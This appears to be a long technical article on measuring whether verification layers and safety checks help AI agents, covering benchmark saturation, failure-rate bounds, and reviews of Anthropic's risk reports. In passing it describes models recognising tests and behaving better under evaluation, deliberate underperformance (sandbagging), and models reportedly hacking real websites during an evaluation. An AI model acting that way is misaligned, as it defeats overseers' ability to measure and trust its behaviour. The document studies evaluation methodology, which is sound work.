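In *POLICYGUARD*, by Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), a second model checks each change to the database before it is made. It reads the whole conversation and the company policy, then approves the change or explains what is missing. In the main experiments, the checking model was the same as the agent's. Kang and colleagues used the same 50 airline tasks but a stricter score, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all four runs.

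| Agent | Passed without layer | Passed with layer | Gain | Share of failed tasks recovered, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4-mini | 20% | 36% | 16 points | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 12 points | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 12 points | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 6 points | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The gain in points falls as the baseline rises, but the share of failures recovered stays between 20% and 23%. The formula predicts this pattern if the layer works equally well for every agent and false blocks do little harm. However, the counts are so small that one more recovered task would have raised Sonnet's share from 21% to 29%. The improvement is statistically significant when the results for the three larger agents are pooled.

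Part of this test was already saturated for Sonnet. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse. Sonnet handled 23 of these correctly in all four runs without the layer, so the layer could add only one. GPT 5.4 handled 18 without the layer and all 24 with it.

Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, an earlier layer that is made of generated code and cannot see the conversation. It raised the score by 12 points with GPT 5.4-mini and 6 with GPT 5.4, but lowered it by 4 with Gemini and 14 with Sonnet. The loss with Sonnet came from the 26 tasks that require a booking or a change. Sonnet completed 13 of these reliably on its own and only 5 with ToolGuard. The same kind of layer can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one, because a strong agent has more successful runs for false blocks to ruin.

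An agent can still complete a task after a block if it can respond to the block. On those 26 tasks, PolicyGuard blocked 93 of Sonnet's 255 attempted changes, yet Sonnet completed 15 tasks, two more than without PolicyGuard. Some of the blocks were correct, such as when the agent had skipped a step. Others were very literal. With Gemini, the checking model once rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer had not answered with the single word "yes". Gemini passed that task in all four runs without the layer and in only one run with it.

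Low baselines don't guarantee large gains. GPT 5.4 passed 22 of 114 telecom tasks on its own, leaving 92 failures to repair, but it passed only 23 with PolicyGuard. Most of the airline gain came from requests that the agent should refuse, and PolicyGuard hardly helped with those on telecom.

#### Errors that are harder to catch

The share of failures a verification layer catches can depend heavily on which model's errors it is checking, though the discussion so far has treated that share as fixed. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this by having 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then having the same models judge the solutions without seeing the reference answers. Most were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all are now old.

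When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, leaving fewer signs for a judge to notice.

If d in the shop's example is 0.17 instead of 0.8, the gain of 0.5 points at a 2% failure rate becomes a loss of 0.3 points. That may be too pessimistic, because judges were also slightly less likely to reject strong models' correct solutions, which lowers w.

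Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit by generating 64 solutions per problem, discarding those the judge rejected, and comparing the share of correct solutions before and after. With GPT-4o as the judge, the benefit was largest for weak to medium models. On one set of problems, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 points. With strong models, the benefit was small, and replacing a weak judge with GPT-4o made little difference.

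This applies to judges that assess an answer by reading it. Code that checks whether a reservation may be cancelled returns the same result however convincing the agent's reasoning is. Such checks may flag fewer violations as models improve, but they should still catch the ones their rules describe.

#### A strong model that gained the most

The largest gain for a strong model comes from *SOTERIA*, by He, Desai and colleagues (2026). Their system has the agent write a plan, checks the plan against formal rules before the agent acts, and then blocks any step that breaks a rule. On retail tasks, the share completed without a violation rose from 46.5% to 90.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, and from 20.2% to 35.1% for GPT-5.4-mini.

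Some of that gain may come from the planning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a verification layer. It does show that a stronger model can benefit more when its score has room to improve, perhaps because it is better at following a sound plan and recovering from a block.

### Harmful steps that a pass-or-fail score misses

The formula describes task success, but many verification layers are meant to prevent harm. If an agent breaks a rule while completing a task, a score based only on the result will count that run as a pass.

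He and colleagues reported both measures. In one comparison on the airline tasks, they added the component that blocks forbidden steps to a version of their system that already had planning. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the tasks before and 62% after. Someone who saw only those two figures would report a null result. Yet the number of violations fell from 22 to 0, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 38% to 62%. (The zero follows from the design, because the component blocks whatever breaks the rules that define a violation. It doesn't show that those rules cover every kind of harm.)

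The overall completion rate and the rate of completion without a violation can also move in opposite directions. On Toolathlon, a set of long office and computer tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without any safeguard and 18.6% with the full system. The share completed without a violation rose from 11.6% to 18.6%.

*Incident-Arena*, by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can repair broken computer services. Its scoring has two parts. The outcome check measures whether the service runs normally again under continued traffic. The safety check measures whether the repair survives a restart, whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and whether protected data and safeguards are intact. The 3,000 runs gave these results:

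| | Passed safety check | Failed safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Passed outcome check | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed outcome check | 246 | 625 |

Agents succeeded in 71% of the runs when judged by outcome alone, but 46.5% of those successes failed the safety check. Not all of these failures were harmful in the ordinary sense, because a repair that disappears after a restart also fails the check.

In one task, a chat application could not send messages. Agents restored the service in all 150 runs, but 135 of those repairs failed the safety check. A verification layer that prevented every unacceptable repair could not have raised the outcome score, which was already 100%.

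### Safety scores can move either way

Comparing safety scores instead solves the problem only if those scores also have room to improve and measure the same thing with and without the layer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe.

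In one scaffold, which resembled a verification layer, a second copy of the model reviewed each answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy could then revise it. Averaged over all models and tests, this lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. For individual models, the change ranged from −3.9 points for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 to +3.8 for Llama 4. The average is good evidence that the reviewer had little overall effect on this mix of models and tests, but it is no evidence that the effect on any particular model was small.

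Another scaffold, map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered each part in a separate model call, and combined the results. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These changes may not mean that the models behaved more or less safely. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the calls that handled parts of a question usually did not see the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking the same questions in open-ended form could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two forms also needed different scoring methods. A layer that rewrites or divides a question can therefore change a safety score by changing the test.

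### Redundant, or never exercised?

Suppose a strong model scores 98% with a verification layer and 98% without it. One reading is that the layer is redundant because the model no longer makes the mistakes it was built to catch. Another is that nothing in the test gave the model much chance to make them. Both readings predict a low firing rate. Leaving false blocks aside, that rate is roughly the product of three factors:

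firing rate ≈ share of runs that invite the mistake × how often the model then makes it × share of mistakes caught

The middle factor is small if the layer is redundant, and the first is small if the test never exercised it. The last factor may also be zero because the layer is broken. Reddy and colleagues' system deliberately lets a change through when a check crashes, to avoid false blocks, so a layer whose checks always crashed would never fire.

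In the online shop, the layer rejects refunds larger than the price paid. Suppose it rejects nothing when the model handles the 200 old requests. If only three customers asked for too much, the model's good record on such requests is based on three cases. If 150 did and the model refused them all, it would be much more plausible that the layer rejected nothing because it is redundant.

| | Redundant | Never exercised |
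|---|---|---|
| Tasks that invite the mistake | Many, and similar to real work | Few or none |
| The model's behaviour on them without the layer | It avoids the mistake almost every time | Too few cases to tell |
| The layer's response to a known mistake | It rejects the mistake | It rejects the mistake |
| What the null result supports | Removing the layer for similar work | No decision about the layer |

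The third row is the same for both readings because it only rules out a broken layer. Researchers can test the layer with planted faults. The number of clean cases they need depends on how rare a failure must be before the shop can ignore it.

A verification layer can also go untested when the model is too weak. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) set out to study confident wrong answers, using a model with 8 billion parameters on questions that require several searches. The agents without verification repeated searches until they hit a limit, so they never got far enough to give a wrong answer. Afoud and Wu rightly report the hypothesis as untested. In informal runs with larger models, the endless searching stopped and confident wrong answers appeared. The judge model caught some that no program check had rejected. A layer can therefore become redundant for one kind of mistake when another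 kind is starting to matter.

Few public benchmarks test a layer that enforces company rules. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second one and found none that met their three requirements: the tools must carry out forbidden actions silently, the scoring must detect the resulting wrong state, and the tasks must tempt the agent to break the rules. The closest candidate was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, but its cooperative requests rarely led to violations, and only one of five checks fired.

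The best evidence here that the checks are redundant is that Sonnet 4.6 refused correctly in 23 of 24 airline tasks. That result covers one model, one kind of mistake and customers who mostly tell the truth. In a τ²-bench task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 succeeded at most once in 16 runs without the checks, and in all 16 with them. So even if the checks are redundant when customers are honest, they may not be when customers lie.

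Other results suggest that verification layers are not generally redundant for strong models. The checks rejected changes that GPT-5.2 attempted in 43 of 250 airline runs, and Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations in 50 airline tasks when no checks blocked its actions. These studies did not test their layers on the strongest models of late 2026. Incident-Arena tested GPT-6 Astra without a layer, and the model met both the outcome and the safety standard in 59% of its runs. So even a model that saturates many older benchmarks makes mistakes that a layer might catch.

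## From few observed failures to a claim of safety

Suppose 150 customers of the online shop asked for a refund larger than the price they had paid, and the model, running without a verification layer, refused every request. Before the shop removes the layer, it needs to know how often the model might still approve such a request. The 150 refusals put an upper limit on that rate, but they don't show that it is zero.

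### The rule of three

If the model fails on a share p of such requests, and the requests are independent, the probability of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability of a clean record drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

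p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 150 clean cases the bound is 2%, so if the shop receives 10,000 excessive requests a year, as many as 200 might get through. A perfect score on a benchmark of 164 tasks gives a bound of 1.8%. (The exact interval given earlier for the same score allowed a failure rate of 2.2%, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

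| Failures observed | Upper bound with 164 trials | Trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 2.9% | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 3.8% | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

A system's true failure rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for the test to have a good chance of supporting the claim. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the system will get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of no failures, the true rate has to be about 1 in 13,400. Researchers should fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials after every failure until the bound looks good overstates the evidence.

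### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers failure rates as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

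They also rejected a popular workaround, which was to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that would also take an infeasible amount of testing. A verification layer has the same problem. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases and the layer missed one failure in 100 in its own test, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000 only if the layer catches the model's rare failures as reliably as it caught the test failures. It may not, since judge models catch far fewer of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

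Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose all failure rates seem equally likely before the test. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n are also clean is

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

which is close to one half for any large n. With no other evidence, the shop should therefore put the chance that the model handles the next 150 excessive requests correctly at about 50%. Someone who wants to be confident about a much longer period needs other reasons to trust the system, such as a proof or a long record with similar systems.

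Developers of AI systems usually have easier targets and can run many trials at once. If a refund decision costs 10 cents to test, 29,956 trials cost about 3,000 dollars. For short tasks, running enough trials is often easier than getting the right kind of trials.

### Why the real bound is higher

The table below starts from 3,000 clean trials and breaks one assumption at a time.

| What the shop learns about its 3,000 clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
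|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong with them | 1 in 1,000 |
| They are 300 requests run ten times each, and reruns always agree | 1 in 100 |
| The scorer notices only half of all failures | 1 in 500 |
| The model recognised 90% of them as tests | 1 in 100 when it doesn't suspect a test |
| They lack a kind of request that makes up 5% of real use | about 1 in 20 |

Reruns of the same task tend to give the same result. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Different tasks can also give matching results if a researcher made them from the same few templates.

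The problem in the last row is the most damaging, because running more trials doesn't fix it. If 5% of real customers lie about what they paid and no test customer does, the test doesn't measure how the model treats liars, and the model might approve all of their requests. Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and in follow-up work METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

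Failures can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an evaluation at Anthropic in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Three in 141,006 is about 1 in 47,000. If that rate applied to each run, even perfect graders would have had a 94% chance of finding no such incident in a sample of 2,995 runs.

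#### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A model may also suspect it is being tested without saying so. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, and also tried to estimate its unstated awareness.

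Anthropic argues that test recognition only partly undermines its assessments of whether models behave as intended. Mowshowitz replies that it may undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerous. Bayes' theorem supports his second point. Suppose there is a 5% chance before the test that a model is dangerous, and a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 0.3%. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 4.5%. How often harmless models recognise tests hardly matters to this calculation, but how often a dangerous model would pass matters a lot and is very hard to measure.

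### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only the count of failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating the probability that it triggers the unwanted behaviour. If a researcher tries each query only once, one that triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe, and so will one that triggers it once in a trillion. Estimating these probabilities helps researchers predict what will happen when millions of people use the model.

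The method is based on how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth riskiest 10⁻⁶. The tenth riskiest of 1,000 queries should be roughly as risky as the riskiest of 100. So a tenfold increase in queries reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries, 1.8 at 100,000 and 1.2 at a million, which is a probability of about 1 in 15. The test probably produced no failures, yet the forecast is that a million user queries would include one that often causes a failure.

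Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviours like help with dangerous chemistry across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, which makes the method better than counting failures. But it still assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, so it offers little protection against a new kind of request or a model that behaves differently in tests.

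### Are better models harder to audit?

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that they are. The paper is about calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, its calibration error is 10 points. Wang derives a floor for how precisely anyone can estimate the average calibration error from m randomly chosen test questions with known answers:

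floor ≈ (L × ε/m)^(1/3)

Here ε is the model's error rate, and L limits how fast the calibration error can change with confidence. The examples below use L = 1.

The paper also gives a threshold at m × ε ≈ 1, where a test of m tasks with error rate ε is expected to produce about one error. Below this threshold, according to Wang, no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate itself. On 164 tasks, the threshold corresponds to an error rate of 0.6%.

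The chance of seeing at least one error rises gradually with the expected count, from about 10% at 0.1 to 63% at 1 and 95% at 3 (the rule of three again), although Wang calls this a sharp transition. The constant in the proof guarantees impossibility only below an expected count of about 0.03, so the threshold is best read as an order of magnitude.

Whether better models are harder to audit depends on the precision that the auditor wants. With 10,000 questions, the formula gives these floors:

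| Error rate | Floor | Floor divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5 points | 0.16 |
| 5% | 1.7 points | 0.34 |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.46 points | 4.6 |

Estimates get more precise in percentage points as the model improves. Auditing gets harder only if the acceptable margin of error shrinks along with the error rate, and Wang assumes that it does. That is often a fair assumption for safety, because the difference between one failure in 1,000 and two can matter a great deal. An auditor who wants the floor to be no larger than the error rate ε needs about 1/ε² questions, which is 10,000 at an error rate of 1% and a million at 0.1%.

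#### The claim about published safety improvements

Wang also claims that "most published safety improvements are below the verification floor". The evidence is a list of 11 benchmarks, on seven of which the typical improvement is smaller than the floor. But these are improvements in scores, and the floor is for calibration error. Wang gives a different floor for comparing accuracy later in the same paper:

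accuracy floor = 2 × √[ε(1 − ε)/n]

where n is the number of questions. Only four of the 11 benchmarks concern truthfulness, bias or toxic language. The rest test knowledge, reasoning or programming. With Wang's own error rates and sizes, the two floors for those four are:

| Benchmark | Typical improvement (points) | Calibration floor | Accuracy floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 5 to 15 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
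| BBQ, one category | 3 to 10 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| ToxiGen | 5 to 12 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| WinoGender | 2 to 8 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

Wang compares the midpoint of each range with the floor. By that method, all four benchmarks are above the accuracy floor, and only one of the full list of 11, a single subject of MMLU, is below it. The accuracy floor is somewhat too low, because it describes the uncertainty in one score rather than in the difference between two. Multiplying it by √2 corrects this for unpaired scores and puts GPQA very slightly below the floor as well.

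The claim about safety improvements therefore doesn't follow. Wang does use the accuracy floor in 64 comparisons between older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and there 77% of the gaps are large enough to count as real. The paper's point about rare errors still holds despite this objection, because an auditor can't learn much about errors from a test that is likely to contain none.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

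A failure counts against the model in the refund test, but it is reassuring when a developer tests whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out AI research without people. If a model can't complete a two-hour research task, it probably can't do a researcher's job. If it completes nearly every two-hour task, it might be able to do the job or it might fail at anything that takes a week, because the results give only a lower bound on its ability.

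The reassuring result also depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. On one of Anthropic's automated research tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Failure supports a claim of limited ability only if the testers have good grounds to rule out both a poor scaffold and sandbagging.

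#### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons make the upper limit of a test visible. METR collected over a hundred software tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each takes a human expert. For each AI agent, it fits a curve for the probability of success at each task length. The curve can be written as

P = 1/[1 + (t/h)^k]

where t is the length of the task for a human and k is the steepness of the curve. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. (This measures the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the agent can work.)

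When agents still fail many of the long tasks, the results show where the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Suppose an agent passes 80% of 16-hour tasks and the suite has no tasks longer than that. Its horizon is 40 hours if the curve's steepness, k, is 1.5, and 116 hours if k is 0.7. An agent that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate k, so the data can't determine which figure is right, but they do support the claim that the horizon on such tasks is more than 16 hours.

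METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Under the rule of three, an agent would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to show 99% reliability at a single task length. METR's evaluation has about 1,000 runs in total, six per task, spread across all lengths.

### Anthropic's risk reports

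Anthropic's safety policy sets stricter requirements for models with certain capabilities. In early 2026, one of these was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below levels it had set on benchmark tasks. By February, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels.

Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold. It argued that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks is much easier than doing the whole job, which requires sustained work and collaboration. The distinction is sensible, but the benchmarks could no longer support it. The conclusion rested mainly on staff members' impressions and a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could do the job with current or near-future scaffolds.

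METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious weaknesses in the survey. The lowest available answer to the main question was a chance of less than 50% within three months, so if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have given the most reassuring answer. Five initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later said that they had misread the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with the employees whose answers implied low risk.

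METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example if people still chose the direction but models did the experiments. It nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, namely its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It recommended adding an answer such as "less than 1%" and tracking other signs of progress, such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency.

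#### The August report

By August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic now considered whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and judged that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the report's statement that "we are less confident in this assessment".

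The remaining measures implied different rates of improvement. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the report, was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work rather than general use.

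Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the change, so saturated tests don't explain it. A large part of the company's case is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding harmful actions. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their agreement therefore depends mainly on evidence that capabilities are limited, which saturation weakens.

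METR published a second review, on automated research, in November, after Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence behind its conclusions had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outside readers can't check which interpretation is most convincing.

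## How to make the comparison informative again

When two conditions tie near the ceiling, researchers can look for a difference with harder tasks, weaker models, planted errors or another outcome measure. Each option tests something slightly different from the original comparison, and each can mislead in a different way.

### Harder tasks

Tasks that the baseline often fails leave room for improvement, and each one gives more information about ability than a task the baseline nearly always passes. A difference on such tasks supports a conclusion about work of that difficulty. How much the difference matters to a user depends on how common such work is.

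The way researchers select hard tasks can bias the comparison. If they run the baseline once, keep only the tasks it failed, and test the new condition on those, almost any new condition will look like an improvement, even one identical to the baseline.

Suppose the online shop has 1,000 old refund requests. The model decides the 950 routine ones correctly 98% of the time and the 50 difficult ones 40% of the time. The table shows what to expect if the shop runs the same model twice.

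| Requests | Failed in the first run | Of those, passed in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 950 routine | 19 | 18.6 |
| 50 difficult | 30 | 12.0 |
| Total | 49 | 30.6 |

The model scored 0% on these 49 requests in the first run because the shop chose only requests that it had failed. In the second run it passes about 62% of them. If the shop had switched on a useless check between the two runs, the check would seem to have fixed most of the failures. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme are partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. About 31 of the other 951 requests, which passed the first time, now fail. The total score is therefore the same in both runs, but a researcher who kept only the failures won't see that.

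Chance failures are common in real agents. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of web agents, classified 188 tasks as hard after one run of each agent. Only 158 still counted as hard after five runs, so 16% of the original group had been classified as hard by chance. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Failures are more stable in other settings. Nguyen's *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding model eight times on 128 tasks, and the model never solved 83 of them.

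To remove this kind of luck, the researcher discards the runs used to choose the tasks and runs both conditions again on those tasks. The shop's baseline would then score about 62% on the 49 requests, and so would a useless check. The new runs can be expensive, though. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

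Verification layers that return failed work for another attempt need a similar precaution. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests web-programming agents with a simulated user who gives feedback only after a first attempt has failed. This user could not have affected the first attempts, yet first-attempt results with and without the user differed on 113 of 980 tasks. Some second attempts will also succeed by luck, so the value of the feedback is the gain over a second attempt without it.

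#### A bias that fresh runs leave in place

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each always fail 20 tasks, and the two sets don't overlap. On the 20 tasks that A fails, A will score 0% and B 100% in every fresh run. The gap is real for those tasks, but it isn't evidence that B is better overall.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much question difficulty can affect a comparison. Two versions of a small Llama model were asked the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall. Among the questions that the older version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved reliably and none got reliably worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got reliably worse and none reliably improved. Some of this is arithmetic, since a score of 20% has little room to fall. Still, testing only the hard questions would have shown a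 large improvement, and testing only the easy ones would have shown a large decline.

This bias hides the harm a verification layer can do. If the test contains only tasks that the baseline always fails, the layer has no successful runs to block by mistake, so even a layer that rejects nearly everything will score no worse than the baseline.

Researchers can avoid both biases by choosing tasks without using results from either condition. For example, they could choose tasks by how long a human expert needs, or by whether a third model fails them. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested how well 12 models review hardware designs, and built a hard set from the 22 pairs of designs that at least six models got wrong. He presents the set as a target for future models, because it would give biased estimates for the 12 models used to select it.

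#### Choosing the best of several changes

Selecting a winner creates the same problem as selecting tasks. In each of three rounds, Nguyen tried several changes to a coding agent on 48 tasks, then tested the best one once on new tasks.

| Round | Changes tried | Lead of the best one over the baseline | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
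| 3 | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

Nguyen estimates that the best of five changes with no real effect would beat the baseline by 2.4 points on average. The third winner may be a real improvement, but its p-value of 0.04 was above the 0.025 threshold set in advance.

Public leaderboards have this bias too. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) used half of each benchmark's tasks to pick a winner and the other half to score it again. The winner's first score was off by 2.4 points on average. The paper estimates that the top score on the full SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, is 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

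#### Tasks that are hard because they are broken

Selecting tasks that models fail also selects faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports average pass rates before and after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, repaired some of its tasks. The rate rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and from 5% to 69% on an image-classification task. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old scorer had accepted wrong answers. Researchers therefore need to inspect hard tasks by hand before they interpret a low score as a lack of ability.

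### A weaker model as a control

A sensitivity control is a condition known to differ, which researchers include to show that the test can detect a difference. A weaker model can serve this purpose, as the tiny Qwen model did in İşcan's study. If a check raises a weak model's score by 20 points, then the weak model makes errors on the tasks, the check catches some of them, and the scorer registers the corrections. This rules out a broken check or scorer as the reason a strong model scores the same with and without the check.

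A gain on a weaker model doesn't show that the strong model benefits too. The best scaffold in *AI4AI at Test-Time* raised a weaker model's score by 0.423, to 0.912 out of 1, partly by enforcing the answer format and by solving some problems with ordinary program code. A strong model that already formats its answers correctly and solves those problems has nothing to gain from either. The errors it still makes may also be harder for a judge model to catch.

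Adding a middle tier makes the extrapolation only a little safer. On the harder GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku and 10 for Sonnet in Starace's main analysis. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a smaller gap for Opus, but it was 14 points. (The scaffolds did not all have the same tools, so these gaps don't come from their structure alone.)

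Some developers may want to screen ten designs for a check on a cheap model, then test the best one on an expensive model. The screen is good for finding designs that crash or reject everything, but it ranks the rest poorly because a weak model may be unable to respond to a justified rejection. In Reddy and colleagues' airline experiment, the stronger model gained more from each run with a rejection than the weaker one did, so screening with the weaker model could have eliminated a useful check.

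A closer control is the strong model itself with a known handicap. The shop could give it a returns policy with one paragraph missing and see whether the score drops. If the score drops by 30 points, the test can detect a gap of that size, but it might still miss a gap of 2 points.

### Planted faults

Researchers can test a verification layer by giving it mistakes directly instead of waiting for a strong model to make them.

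The idea comes from software engineering. In fault seeding, someone hides a known number of bugs in a program, and testers search it without knowing which bugs are planted. Suppose they find 40 of 50 planted bugs and also 12 natural ones. They found 80% of the planted bugs, so a first guess is that they also found 80% of the natural ones. That would mean the program had 15 natural bugs, with three still hidden. The guess assumes that natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones.

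Mutation testing plants errors automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "greater than" turned into "greater than or equal to", and runs the program's tests on every copy. The share of altered copies that fail a test measures how thorough the tests are. Some changes don't affect what the program does, and engineers have to leave those out of the count because no test could catch them.

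The shop can test its layer the same way. It takes 200 correct refund decisions, makes a copy of each with one error added, and gives the layer all 400.

| Given to the layer | Rejected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 decisions with a planted error | 170 | 85% caught | 79% to 89% |
| 200 correct decisions | 4 | 2% falsely blocked | 0.8% to 5.0% |

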